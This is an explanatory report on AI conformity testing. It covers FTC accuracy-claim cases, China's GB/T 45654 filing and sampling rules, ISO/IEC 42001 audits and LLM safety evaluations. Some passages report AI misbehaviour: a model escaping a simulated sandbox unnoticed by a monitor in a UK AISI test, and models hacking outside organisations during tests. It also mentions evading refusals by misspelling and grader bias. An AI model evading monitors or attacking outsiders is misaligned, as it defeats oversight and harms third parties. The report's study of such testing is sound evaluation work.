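Consumer-protection law applies even when no contract mentions a standard. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims by almost any business. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. On general text it was 53 per cent accurate, little better than chance. The FTC alleged that the underlying model was built to classify academic writing. In ISO/IEC 24029's terms, the company had taken a result from one domain of use and advertised it for another. The settlement bars Workado from making such claims without evidence.

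Texas's attorney general reached a settlement in 2024 with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, and the attorney general considered that figure probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing, but agreed to explain how it defines and calculates any such measure it advertises. A good robustness standard would require much the same disclosure. Similarly, a signatory of the September accord that told customers it had an outside auditor but never hired one could face a deception case, whether or not the accord is legally binding.

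The weakness of relying on consumer-protection law is that a company can face legal action for publishing a false accuracy figure but is much safer publishing none. The law therefore discourages false claims but does little to make companies test their systems.

### Should the standards stay voluntary?

Industry generally favours voluntary guidance. In its comments on a planned NIST standard for testing AI, TechNet (2025), an association of technology executives, praised NIST for helping companies design suitable tests instead of mandating particular methods. Schlenoff's slides quote Schneider Electric supporting the idea that developers should assess the risks of their own uses, and quote IBM and PepsiCo on the NIST framework's influence abroad. NIST chose those quotations to illustrate its own success, and companies have an interest in avoiding compulsory tests. Still, their argument has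 some force, because no single test would suit chatbots, chest scans and cars.

Voluntary guidance is also faster to produce. NIST published the Generative AI Profile nine months after the 2023 order, while the European robustness standard still had no draft three years after the Commission's first request. NIST could work faster partly because following its text would not give companies a legal presumption of conformity, so they had less reason to fight over each clause.

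In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), Taylor, who helped to establish CAISI and now runs the AI company Axiomatic AI, argues that powerful systems need consistent checks against public safety benchmarks that people can interpret. Taylor cites the summer's incidents, in which models from three developers hacked outside organisations during tests, as a sign that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's capacity to check them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting high-stakes AI outputs purely on institutional faith, without verifiable evidence.

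If a benchmark is fully public, developers can train their models on its questions. NIST's new platform suggests a compromise, in which the method and scores are public but the test data stay secret. The government could likewise publish which models it had tested on the classified hacking benchmark and whether each crossed the threshold, without releasing any exercises.

How well voluntary guidance works depends mainly on who suffers when a system fails. If the chest-scan network performs badly, the hospital may lose money and face lawsuits, so it has good reason to require tests in the contract. Voluntary guidance works reasonably well there because a motivated buyer can use it to decide what to ask for. The organisations whose systems the models entered were not customers and had no contract in which to demand safeguards. A job applicant also does not choose the chatbot that ranks the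 applications. In such cases the people at risk have no bargaining power, and the company that does have it may save money by testing less.

Congress could make a small part of the current arrangements compulsory without writing every test method into law. It could require developers of the most advanced models to hire an independent auditor, publish the auditor's main findings and report serious incidents by a deadline. NIST could keep updating the test methods as voluntary guidance. The six signatories have already promised to hire an independent auditor, so that requirement would add little to their burden, and the law would also apply to competitors that never signed.

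## Meeting China's requirements for generative AI

In China, a company must normally assess a chatbot and file it with the authorities before offering it to the public. The assessment follows a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which sets the sample sizes and pass marks that NIST leaves to each organisation. For example, at least 90 per cent of the chatbot's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks listed in the standard. Most of those risks concern harmful or forbidden content, including political content, so passing is weak evidence of robustness.

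Most examples in this section are about a company that plans to launch a homework chatbot for schoolchildren. The chest-scan network and the job-ranking chatbot would probably fall outside the rules, because only hospitals and employers use them.

### How a recommended standard becomes binding

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, writes the binding rules, handles the filings and punishes offenders. TC260 supplies the technical detail but cannot refuse a filing or fine anyone.

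China regulates generative AI services mainly through the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service able to influence public opinion or mobilise people. That description is broad. A chatbot that answers children's questions about history could influence opinion, so its provider should assume that both requirements apply.

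The measures give little detail, so TC260 wrote the standard to provide it. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* matches the draft's clauses to the measures. For example, it links the rules on data sources to Article 7.

GB/T 45654 is only a recommended standard, so in theory the company could prove its chatbot safe in some other way. But according to its introduction and scope, the standard supports filing, registration and testing, and regulators can use it as a reference. A company with its own method would have to persuade an official who is used to the standard. The 2024 technical document that preceded it expressly let providers use different measures if they proved the same effect. The 2025 text has no such passage, which probably makes the recommended standard harder to avoid than its predecessor.

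The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, leaves the duties of network operators unchanged but specifies the penalties for breaching them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026). Fines for the most serious breaches of security duties can reach 10 million yuan. A new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research and infrastructure (HSF Kramer, 2025), but it does not make GB/T 45654 compulsory.

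### Filing or registration

The requirements depend on whose model the company uses. If it trains its own, it files the service through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and the national CAC completes the filing. If its chatbot calls a model that another company has already filed, the company only needs to register with the local office. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice listing recent filings, sets out both routes.

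Providers submit a separate algorithm filing to the central CAC under older rules. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call the combination "dual filing". An app that recommends exercises and also writes explanations may therefore need an algorithm filing for the recommendations and a generative AI filing for the explanations.

Once the chatbot is live, it should display the name and number of the filed or registered model in a prominent place or on the product page. Parents can look for that number, but it shows only that the service went through filing or registration.

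App stores also check compliance. Huawei reviews filings and labels before it lists a generative AI app, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026) reports that Apple has added a page where developers can submit compliance declarations for such apps in mainland China. A company that skipped the filing could lose most of its access to customers before any official noticed.

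### Preparing the training data

GB/T 45654, which took effect on 1 November 2025, has chapters on training data, the model and the service, and an appendix on how to assess each. CSET translated the final text, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in May 2026.

The homework company starts by sampling each source of data, such as a website or an open dataset. If more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the company must not collect from that source. It samples again after collection and must leave the source out of training if the share exceeds 5 per cent.

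The company then filters everything it has collected. A source with 4.5 per cent bad content passes the first check, but an unfiltered training set built entirely from such sources would fail the later manual test, which allows only 4 per cent.

Each language and each type of data (text, images, audio and video) needs several sources. The company must combine foreign and domestic data "reasonably", but the standard gives no ratio, so an assessor has to judge what is reasonable. The company must also keep licences for open datasets, records of what it collected from the web, contracts for data it bought and proof of consent for anything its users typed.

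The check on personal information may be the hardest to pass. An assessor draws at least 4,000 items from all the training data, and every item that contains personal information needs the person's consent or another legal basis. If one item in 1,000 lacked both, a sample of 4,000 would have only about a 2 per cent chance of containing no such items. A developer that has collected billions of web pages is very unlikely to have asked everyone named in them for consent, so the result depends heavily on how broadly the assessor interprets "another legal basis".

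Data labellers must complete training and pass an assessment. The same person may not both label and review data within one task. Each item used to teach the model safe behaviour needs approval from at least one reviewer, while for ordinary training tasks it is enough to check a sample from each batch by hand.

### Preparing the model and the service

During training, the company must treat safe output as one of the main measures of the model's quality. It must also inspect the model regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers like the grey square in the poisoned chest scans.

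While the chatbot is running, the company must monitor what users type for injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks. It must keep the computers that train the model separate from those that run it, at least through software, and repeat its safety assessment after important updates. The standard does not define "important", so the company must decide whether a monthly retraining counts.

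Several of the service rules suit a homework chatbot. If the service is for children, guardians must be able to limit the time children spend on it, and the company may not sell children anything unsuited to their legal capacity. Users must have a convenient way to stop the company from training on what they type, for which the standard's example is an option at most four clicks from the main screen. The company must also explain the chatbot's limitations, handle complaints within a stated time, employ enough people to monitor the service, and keep backups.

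Medical, financial and psychological services need protection that matches their risks. A homework chatbot that starts giving advice about depression could therefore face stricter requirements, even if its model has not changed.

### The 31 risks and the tests

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Socialist core values | 8 | Incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography |
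| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets |
| Other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, invasion of privacy |
| Special services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content, or content that does not help the user |

The company builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it at least once a week. The library must cover the first two groups, with at least 200 keywords for each risk to core values and 100 for each kind of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500, so the company can choose how to distribute the other 7,500.

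The company also writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, a separate set of at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse, and another of at least 500 that it should answer. This last set covers topics that include China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". The company must update the question banks monthly.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
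|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type | 96 per cent acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10 per cent of each type | 98 per cent acceptable |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90 per cent acceptable |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90 per cent acceptable |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95 per cent refused |
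| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 5 per cent refused |

The last test stops companies from relying on crude filters that block harmless questions too. A filter that blocked every question containing the word "war" would help the chatbot refuse dangerous requests, but it would also block history homework questions about war.

Of these figures, only the 5 per cent limit for data sources and the 90 per cent mark for answers are formal requirements, because they are in the main text. The sample sizes, refusal rates and other pass marks are in an appendix "for reference". A company could argue that 500 questions were enough, but it would risk its filing to save a few days' work.

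A pass mark of 90 per cent is less lax for a children's product than it may sound, because the company writes the questions to provoke bad answers and the mark applies to the model's answers before any filtering. If the model gives 100 bad answers to 1,000 such questions and a filter catches 95, a user who asked all 1,000 would see five. The standard sets no pass mark for the share of bad answers that reach users, which matters more to parents.

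### How often a failing chatbot passes

Suppose the homework chatbot's true rate of acceptable answers is 89 per cent, just below the mark. In a sample of 1,000 the company should expect 890 acceptable answers, and it needs 900. The standard deviation, which measures how much the count varies by chance, is

√(1,000 × 0.89 × 0.11) = 9.9 answers

The chatbot therefore needs to do about one standard deviation better than expected, which happens about one time in six.

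| True rate of acceptable answers | Chance of passing with 1,000 questions |
|---|---|
| 88 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 89 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 53 per cent |
| 91 per cent | 88 per cent |
| 92 per cent | 99 per cent |

These figures assume that the company draws from a much larger bank of questions. If the bank has only 2,000 questions and the chatbot answers exactly 89 per cent of them acceptably, the sample covers half the bank and the chance of passing falls to about 9 per cent. Either way, the test separates good chatbots from bad ones fairly well. It is better designed than the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, which sets no minimum sample size.

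The software check adds less than it seems to. If the software detected only 80 per cent of the bad answers, it would score the same chatbot at about 91 per cent and pass it 92 times in 100. With separate samples, the chatbot would have about a 15 per cent chance of passing both checks, compared with 17 per cent for the manual check alone.

A larger weakness is that the pass mark applies to the average. In a bank of 2,000 questions, the minimum of 50 on terrorism makes up only 2.5 per cent. A chatbot that failed every question on terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, and answered everything else perfectly, would score about 92.5 per cent. It would pass, although an official who read those answers would surely object. A minimum score for each risk would close this gap, but 50 questions are too few to measure a single risk precisely.

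The company also writes its own questions, so it decides how hard the test is, even though the Chinese standard fixes the threshold that ISO/IEC 24029 would let users set. A company that asks "How do I build a bomb?" will get a better score than one that hides the same request in a story about a chemistry teacher. Two chatbots' scores are therefore comparable only if both answered the same questions. The CAC could keep a secret question bank for this purpose, as NIST keeps the data for its evaluation platform secret.

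### What changed from the 2024 document

The Standardization Administration of China published the earlier technical document through TC260. The national standard keeps most of that document's figures but omits several of its rules.

| Subject | 2024 technical document | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Another company's foundation model | The authorities must have it on file | No such rule |
| Chips and software | Assess the security of the supply chain | No such rule |
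| Assessment report | At least three responsible people sign an in-house report | No rule on signatures |
| Manual check of training data | 4,000 items in all | 4,000 items of each type |
| Checks on answers | People, keywords and a classification model, each with 1,000 questions | People and software, each with 1,000 questions |
| Backdoors | Not mentioned | Regular inspection |
| Models that run on a phone or other device | Not mentioned | Separate rules on updates, logs and keywords |

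The first change was already in the May 2024 draft. Geopolitechs saw it as a response to criticism from China's AI industry, since it let companies adapt open models such as Meta's Llama 3. A company that adapts an unfiled foreign model should still expect to go through the full filing procedure, because the simpler registration route is for apps that call a model already on file.

The 2024 document also told providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help someone make biological weapons. The new standard omits this passage. Because the passage contained no test, removing it changes little in practice, but the compulsory assessment is now even less relevant to the dangers that worry many AI researchers. TC260's non-binding governance framework covers some of these dangers.

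The new standard explains how to check each requirement. For most clauses, it lists what the assessor should examine, what result to expect and when to record a failure. Two assessors with the same files should therefore agree more often than they would have in 2024.

### What the score says about robustness

The homework chatbot could pass every numerical test and still give wrong answers. If it told a child that 7 × 8 is 54, the answer would contain none of the 29 risks in the first four groups. The fifth group includes gross inaccuracy, but only for services with higher safety requirements, such as medical or financial ones. For other chatbots, the company has to show that it has taken technical measures to improve accuracy, but there is no numerical minimum for accuracy.

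The standard also has no robustness test in the engineering sense, such as swapping two letters in a question, or asking it in a regional dialect, and checking whether the answer stays the same. The clause on adversarial attacks comes closest. The assessor checks compliance with it by reading the company's monitoring rules, its plan for detecting attacks and its logs, without attacking the chatbot, so a company with excellent paperwork could pass even if its detector were weak.

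The company could easily turn the refusal test into a robustness test by asking its 300 forbidden questions twice, once as written and once with typing errors, and comparing the results. If the chatbot refused 290 the first time and 240 the second, its refusal rate would drop from about 97 to 80 per cent. This would show that children could get round the safeguards by misspelling a word.

Longer conversations are also important to test, because a user can begin with harmless questions and move to harmful ones later. According to Xinhua, the Chinese developer Zhipu cross-checks conversations in which the user's intention reverses. The standard does not require such tests, even though they would resemble real use more closely than isolated questions do.

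### Chinese standards that do cover robustness

Engineers who want to test robustness need other standards. GB/T 42888-2023, in force since 1 March 2024, sets security requirements for machine-learning algorithms and gives methods and a procedure for assessing them. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Information security technology* (2023) applies it to algorithms and the services that use them, so it could cover the chest-scan network as well as a chatbot. GB/T 45225-2025 covers how to evaluate deep-learning algorithms, the kind behind large neural networks.

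CSAS's *人工智能算法安全评估规范* (2025) builds on both. It is a group standard, meaning an association issued it and companies adopt it voluntarily. It covers an algorithm's stability and resistance to outside threats, from design to updates, and describes how to verify each requirement.

The CSAS text also gives a third definition of an adversarial example, alongside the ISO and European ones. It requires that the small disturbance be able to cause a wrong output with "relatively high probability" (较高概率). If an attacker alters a chest scan and a network with some randomness in its processing misreads it in 2 runs out of 100, the scan might not count under this definition, although a tester using the ISO one could include it.

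These standards matter less to a chatbot company than GB/T 45654 does, because the company's filing does not depend on them in the same way. GB/T 45654 does not list GB/T 42888 among its references. The company could run a robustness test for its own benefit or because a customer demanded one, but the rules for launching a chatbot give it little reason to. TC260 could change that by adding one perturbation test from the existing standards to the appendix of GB/T 45654.

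The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, gives broader advice. CNCERT/CC, a state cybersecurity centre, organised the drafting under the CAC's guidance. The recommended measures include training a model on altered inputs so that it learns to resist them (adversarial training), being able to return to an earlier version of a model, and checking outside tools for vulnerabilities before deployment. Geopolitechs compares the first version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual. However, the second version sets no thresholds that an inspector could use to fail a system.

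### Labels on AI-generated content

The labelling standard GB 45438-2025 has been mandatory since 1 September 2025. It requires an explicit label that people can see or hear, such as the words "generated by AI" on a picture, and an implicit label in the file's metadata that software can read.

The standard requires the text on a picture to be at least 5 per cent as high as the picture's shorter side. If the homework chatbot draws a volcano in an image 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high, the characters must be at least 54 pixels high.

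The metadata should contain information on the nature of the content, the provider's name or code, and a number for the item, according to a case in Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026). A company in Sichuan had offered AI chat and image generation through a WeChat mini program without adding any of this metadata. It had also left visible labels off exported files and skipped the safety assessment. The authorities ordered it to take the program offline.

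Labels on AI-generated images are easy to lose or remove. A screenshot normally loses the original metadata, and anyone can crop a caption from the edge of a picture. The rules make it easy to punish a provider that never adds labels, but they are much less useful for identifying a fake that someone has altered to deceive people.

### Mandatory standards to come and ISO standards

TC260 set up a working group on AI security, WG9, in spring 2026. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) reports that the group has 89 member organisations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens. The group discussed eight new projects for the year and five standards already under development at its first meeting. Two of the projects it considered would lead to mandatory standards.

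In April 2026, the CAC issued rules for AI services that imitate human companions, and the rules took effect in July (Merits & Tree, *人工智能月刊*, 2026). WG9's leaders do not expect the supporting standard to be approved until April 2027. China did not postpone its rules, as the EU did when it had a similar gap between law and standards, so for about nine months providers have to work out for themselves what the regulator will accept.

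The second covers AI agents and would set requirements on permissions, tool use, human intervention in risky operations and emergency shutdown. An agent that books a school trip might have to ask a teacher before paying. Some participants object that the technology is immature and that nobody has clearly defined an "intelligent agent". Their objection about the definition is reasonable, because without one a company can't tell whether a mandatory standard applies to its product. But an emergency shutdown is easy to test and useful for any system that can spend money.

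Some TC260 publications are not becoming mandatory. Its ethics guidelines of May 2026, for example, contain nine principles, such as keeping humans in control, and serve as a reference for companies and regulators (see the official interpretation, TC260, 2026).

China also adopts international standards. GB/T 45081-2024 adopts ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, without technical changes. A company that already meets ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse its procedures in China, but these procedures do not replace the tests of a chatbot's answers. TC260's new study group on international standards will compare Chinese and foreign texts and help prepare Chinese proposals. If China proposed its sampling rules to ISO, other countries could adopt the minimum sample sizes without the list of political risks.

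### Filings, refusals and penalties

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing and local offices had registered 955 apps and functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China. The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). So 497 services completed the national filing in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 in all of 2025.

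The notice lists successful filings but doesn't give the number of applications or refusals. The review would be close to a formality if 1,300 companies had applied, but very strict if 5,000 had. Publishing the number of refusals and the clauses applicants failed most often would let outsiders judge how much assurance a filing number provides.

In the first stage of a campaign that began in April 2026, Chinese authorities acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. The targets included unfiled models, weak content filters, poisoned data and missing labels, but the published total does not give a figure for each.

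Individual penalties have often been mild. A company in Jiangsu skipped the safety assessment for two websites that passed users' questions to several AI models. It received a warning and an order to correct the problem and discipline those responsible. In the same batch of cases, the authorities fined both a hospital in Henan that had left 700 security vulnerabilities on its computers and the manager in charge. The authorities seem to punish skipping an AI assessment less severely than neglecting ordinary cybersecurity, at least when nobody has shown any harm.

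Enforcement extends to large companies. In April 2026 the CAC announced action against the video editor CapCut and two other apps, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI, for failing to label AI content (TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026)). According to China Daily, local authorities summoned the operators, issued warnings and ordered corrections, and the staff responsible faced strict penalties.

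Local CAC offices fined 521 operators and issued 1,646 warnings in 2025 under China's internet rules as a whole, according to MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026). For a chatbot company, though, removal from the app stores is probably a greater threat than a fine.

In these AI cases, the authorities punished companies for having no assessment or no labels, which are easy to prove, rather than for missing a pass mark. It remains unclear whether they would act against a filed chatbot that scored 88 per cent in a later test.

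### Measurable rules and censorship

The argument for the Chinese approach is that a company knows what it has to do. It can count its keywords, run 1,000 questions and see whether it has passed before it applies. TC260 has said that the 2024 document won broad agreement among regulators and companies, Geopolitechs reports. This is weak evidence because TC260 is judging its own work, but the fast growth in filings suggests that companies find the rules at least workable. European providers still have no robustness standard and might welcome similar clarity.

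The 90 per cent pass mark is exact, but reviewers must apply it using vague categories such as "harming the national image". If a strict reviewer rejects 115 of 1,000 answers and a more lenient one rejects 85 of the same answers, the chatbot passes only with the lenient reviewer. A company that cannot predict which reviewer it will get has good reason to make its chatbot avoid anything doubtful, such as a frank answer to a pupil's question about the famine of 1959 to 1961.

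CSET (2025) objects that the standards target content the Communist Party dislikes. The objection is fair for the first group of risks, because a chatbot could fail for giving a true answer about Chinese politics. The test of questions that the chatbot must answer does not prevent this, since an evasive or official reply is enough to pass. But it would be wrong to dismiss the whole list as censorship, because it also covers racial abuse, privacy breaches and encouragement of self-harm, which parents in any country would want a homework chatbot to avoid.

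CSET also doubts that developers will follow the stricter rules while racing to release new models, and criticises TC260 for publishing texts late. Measurable rules are much less useful if the companies subject to them cannot read them. The government issued GB/T 45654 in April 2025 but did not upload it until the end of June. A companion standard on training data took effect on 1 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standard*, but in mid-December CSET still had not found a public copy of the final text.

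Companies would help both foreign buyers and Chinese users by publishing a separate score for each of the five groups. A school in Singapore considering the homework chatbot could then look at the results on discrimination and personal rights and disregard the political ones. The school cannot tell from a single figure of 93 per cent how safe the chatbot is for its pupils or how heavily its maker has censored it.

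## Checking a claim of conformity

A buyer seldom watches a test take place. The supplier sends a certificate, a score or a report, and the buyer has to work out how much it proves. Four questions help:

1. Would two assessors read the requirement alike?
2. Is there a threshold?
3. Does the test measure the property that the supplier claims?
4. Does the assessor have the skill, access and independence to run the test?

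The United Nations rules for car brakes do well on all four questions. A car moving at 100 kilometres per hour must stop within 70 metres on a road with good grip. Drivers want brakes that stop the car quickly, and an approved test centre can measure the distance without relying on the manufacturer's word. Claims about AI usually do badly on at least one question. Knowing which one helps a buyer, who can fix a missing threshold with a contract clause but needs a different test if the existing one measures the wrong property.

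### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

In July 2026 Suprema, a maker of biometric door-entry systems, obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that an accredited outside body had examined the company's policies, lines of responsibility, risk controls and oversight. Like any management-system certificate, this one does not cover product performance, so a bank that wants to know how often a Suprema reader lets in a stranger will have to ask for that figure separately.

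ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess and treat its risks, and assess how its systems could affect people and society. The organisation must also audit itself, and its top managers must review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, on subjects such as data quality and event logs. The organisation chooses the controls it needs and writes a statement of applicability, which justifies any it leaves out. A buyer should ask for this statement, because two companies with the same certificate may have chosen different controls.

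One of the controls requires the organisation to define and document how it verifies its systems, and by what criteria. Suppose the supplier of the chest-scan network decides that each release may lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy under noise. The network loses 18 points in the test, and the supplier files the result and ships the network. The auditor finds a criterion, a test and a passing result. A good auditor would ask how the 20-point limit follows from the supplier's own risk assessment, but the standard gives no stricter figure to apply instead, so the supplier can keep its certificate and still sell a fragile network.

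Two auditors would probably agree on whether an impact assessment exists, but less often on whether it is adequate. There is no threshold for any product to meet. The audit is reasonable evidence for a supplier's claim that it manages AI risks systematically, but almost no evidence for a claim that its network is robust.

Checking a claim also means reading the certificate's scope. The certification that Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced in November 2024 covered four services, including Amazon Bedrock and Amazon Transcribe, according to AWS. Customers could not rely on it for Amazon's other AI services.

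CEN and CENELEC may also adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard. They submitted the text to enquiry in November 2025 and plan to publish it in January 2028, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*. Adoption alone would not help a provider comply with the AI Act, for which the two bodies wrote EN 18286.

### How an audit samples records

A first certification audit has two stages. The auditors first check that the management system is documented and ready for examination. They then visit the organisation, interview staff and read records to see whether people follow it. Shorter surveillance audits follow in the next two years, and a full re-certification takes place before the end of the third. Amazon Web Services passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings.

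Auditors cannot read everything. Suppose the chest-scan supplier released 60 updates across its products last year and skipped the robustness test for three of them. If the auditor picks eight release records at random, the chance of missing all three is

(52 × 51 × 50) / (60 × 59 × 58) = 0.65

So the auditor will probably find nothing wrong. The auditor would need to read 38 of the 60 records to have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one skipped test. Experienced auditors do better than chance by choosing records that look hurried or unusual, but a company that knows which releases went badly may direct them to other records.

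Certifiers sample a company's sites as well as its documents. When the sites do similar work under central control, a long-standing accreditation rule lets certifiers visit only the square root of their number. A company with 25 such offices can expect visits to five of them at the first audit and three in a surveillance year.

"No findings" therefore means that the auditors found no breach in the records they read. The result also goes out of date quickly. A supplier that retrains its network every month will release about 12 versions between annual audits. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, writes in a report on conformity assessment that AI and the services built on it keep changing, and that traditional one-off assessments struggle to keep up. It doubts that management-system certification alone can show that an organisation governs its AI adequately.

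### What ISO/IEC 42006 asks of auditors

A certifier experienced in auditing factories may have no staff who can tell a training set from a test set. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, addresses this gap. ISO (2025) describes it as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Certifiers use it to audit against ISO/IEC 42001, and accreditation bodies use it to assess certifiers. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) links the need for specific competence criteria to the newness of the market.

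The standard has clauses on conflicts of interest, the technical competence of staff, outside experts, remote audits and the sampling of sites. The table of contents in ISO (2025) also lists a mandatory annex on audit time, followed by several pages of worked examples. Audit time matters because certifiers compete for clients, and the easiest way to undercut a rival is to send one auditor for two days instead of two auditors for four. A common minimum audit time makes this less tempting.

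ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certifiers from consulting on the management systems they certify. But because clients choose and pay their certifiers, a strict certifier risks losing business to a lenient one, unless the lenient one loses its accreditation.

These rules should make auditors more skilled and more consistent, but even an excellent auditor will not normally run the network on any scans during an audit.

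### A robustness report on an image classifier

Suppose the hospital has asked for test results, and the supplier of the chest-scan network reports that accuracy falls by 6 points under noise, against a threshold of 7. The supplier chose that threshold itself, with the consequences described in the section on ISO/IEC 24029.

Reports often omit details that assessors need to repeat a test in the same way. For example, the hospital's software might double the contrast of each scan before passing it to the network. That would also double any noise an assessor had already added, but not noise added afterwards. Two assessors could therefore run different tests and both honestly describe them as "noise with a standard deviation of ten grey levels". The report should include the code, or at least a few altered scans that someone else can compare with their own.

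The test may also cover less than the claim does. Computer-generated noise usually changes each pixel independently, producing speckles, whereas a dirty detector leaves streaks. A network that works on speckled images may fail on streaked ones, so a report can fairly call it "robust to noise" only if the report names the kind of noise tested.

Mistakes by the radiologists who labelled the test scans are harder to notice. If 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, and the errors have nothing to do with the network's own, a network with a true accuracy of *a* will appear to have an accuracy of

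0.95*a* + 0.05(1 − *a*) = 0.05 + 0.9*a*

Every measured difference in accuracy then shrinks by a tenth. A network that loses 7.5 points under noise would appear to lose 6.75, and would pass. The remedy is to have two radiologists label a few hundred of the scans separately and report how often they disagree.

Of the three kinds of evidence discussed here, a robustness report is the easiest for a determined buyer to check. Capable assessors are comparatively easy to find, since anyone with ordinary programming skills, access to the network and a set of labelled scans can repeat the test in a day or so. The hospital could set aside 500 of its own scans that the supplier has never seen, have its radiologists label them, and ask a university or testing laboratory to run the network. This takes some of the radiologists' time, but it tests the network on data from the hospital where it will be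 used, rather than on data the supplier chose.

### A safety evaluation of a language model

Suppose a company sells a general-purpose language model and reports that the model gave harmless answers to 98 per cent of the questions in a safety evaluation. "Harmless" has no agreed meaning, and the model can do thousands of things that the questions did not cover.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how researchers build such tests. They used keywords and a language model to narrow down 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, then had 29 experts review the 445 that introduced a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a way of scoring them. About 78 per cent of these papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, including those of "harmlessness".

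The review also gives an idea of how well experts agree. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers and answered the same multiple-choice questions about them. Their average agreement was 0.524, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That corresponds to giving the same answer about 76 per cent of the time on a question with two possible answers, and about 64 per cent of the time on one with four. The reviewers were specialists with a written guide, reading published papers. Auditors judging whether a company's safety measures are "appropriate" have a vaguer task and would probably agree less.

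Many evaluations use another language model as the grader, which is cheap, but the model can give the same wrong grade every time. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 models as judges of which of two answers was safer. Apologetic wording alone could skew a judge's preferences by up to 98 per cent. A chatbot that begins "I'm sorry, but" and then gives dangerous instructions might get a better grade than it deserves. An assessor should ask how often the automated grader agreed with people on a sample of the same answers, and should read some of the answers on which they disagreed.

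A model's success rate on a test depends on whether the runs in which it refused to try are included. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked several models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a model can reach. A monitor checked each model's actions but could not read its reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The Chinese news site iFeng reports these figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) and adds that the model refused to try in 64 per cent of all runs. The 45 per cent figure excludes these refusals.

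If an assessor counts the refusals as runs without an escape, the rate is 0.36 × 45 per cent, or about 16 per cent. The higher figure is better for judging what the model can do, and the lower one for judging how often it escapes when someone asks. If a rule required a company to "report the escape rate", either figure would be correct. UK AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so neither figure is the rate for the product that customers use.

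China's standard for generative AI services sets pass marks. Outside China, if a safety evaluation has a threshold, the developer usually chooses it.

### Do test results predict behaviour in use?

Only 53 per cent of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covered conference papers up to 2024, so commercial evaluations and newer research may be better or worse. Still, companies often report their models' scores on published benchmarks, and any faults in a benchmark affect those scores.

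One of their examples is a mathematics exam that forbids calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model that does well on the exam may still do poorly with larger numbers, and a company that advertised its score as "mathematical ability" would be claiming more than the exam tests. Changing the numbers in each question and comparing the scores would expose the problem.

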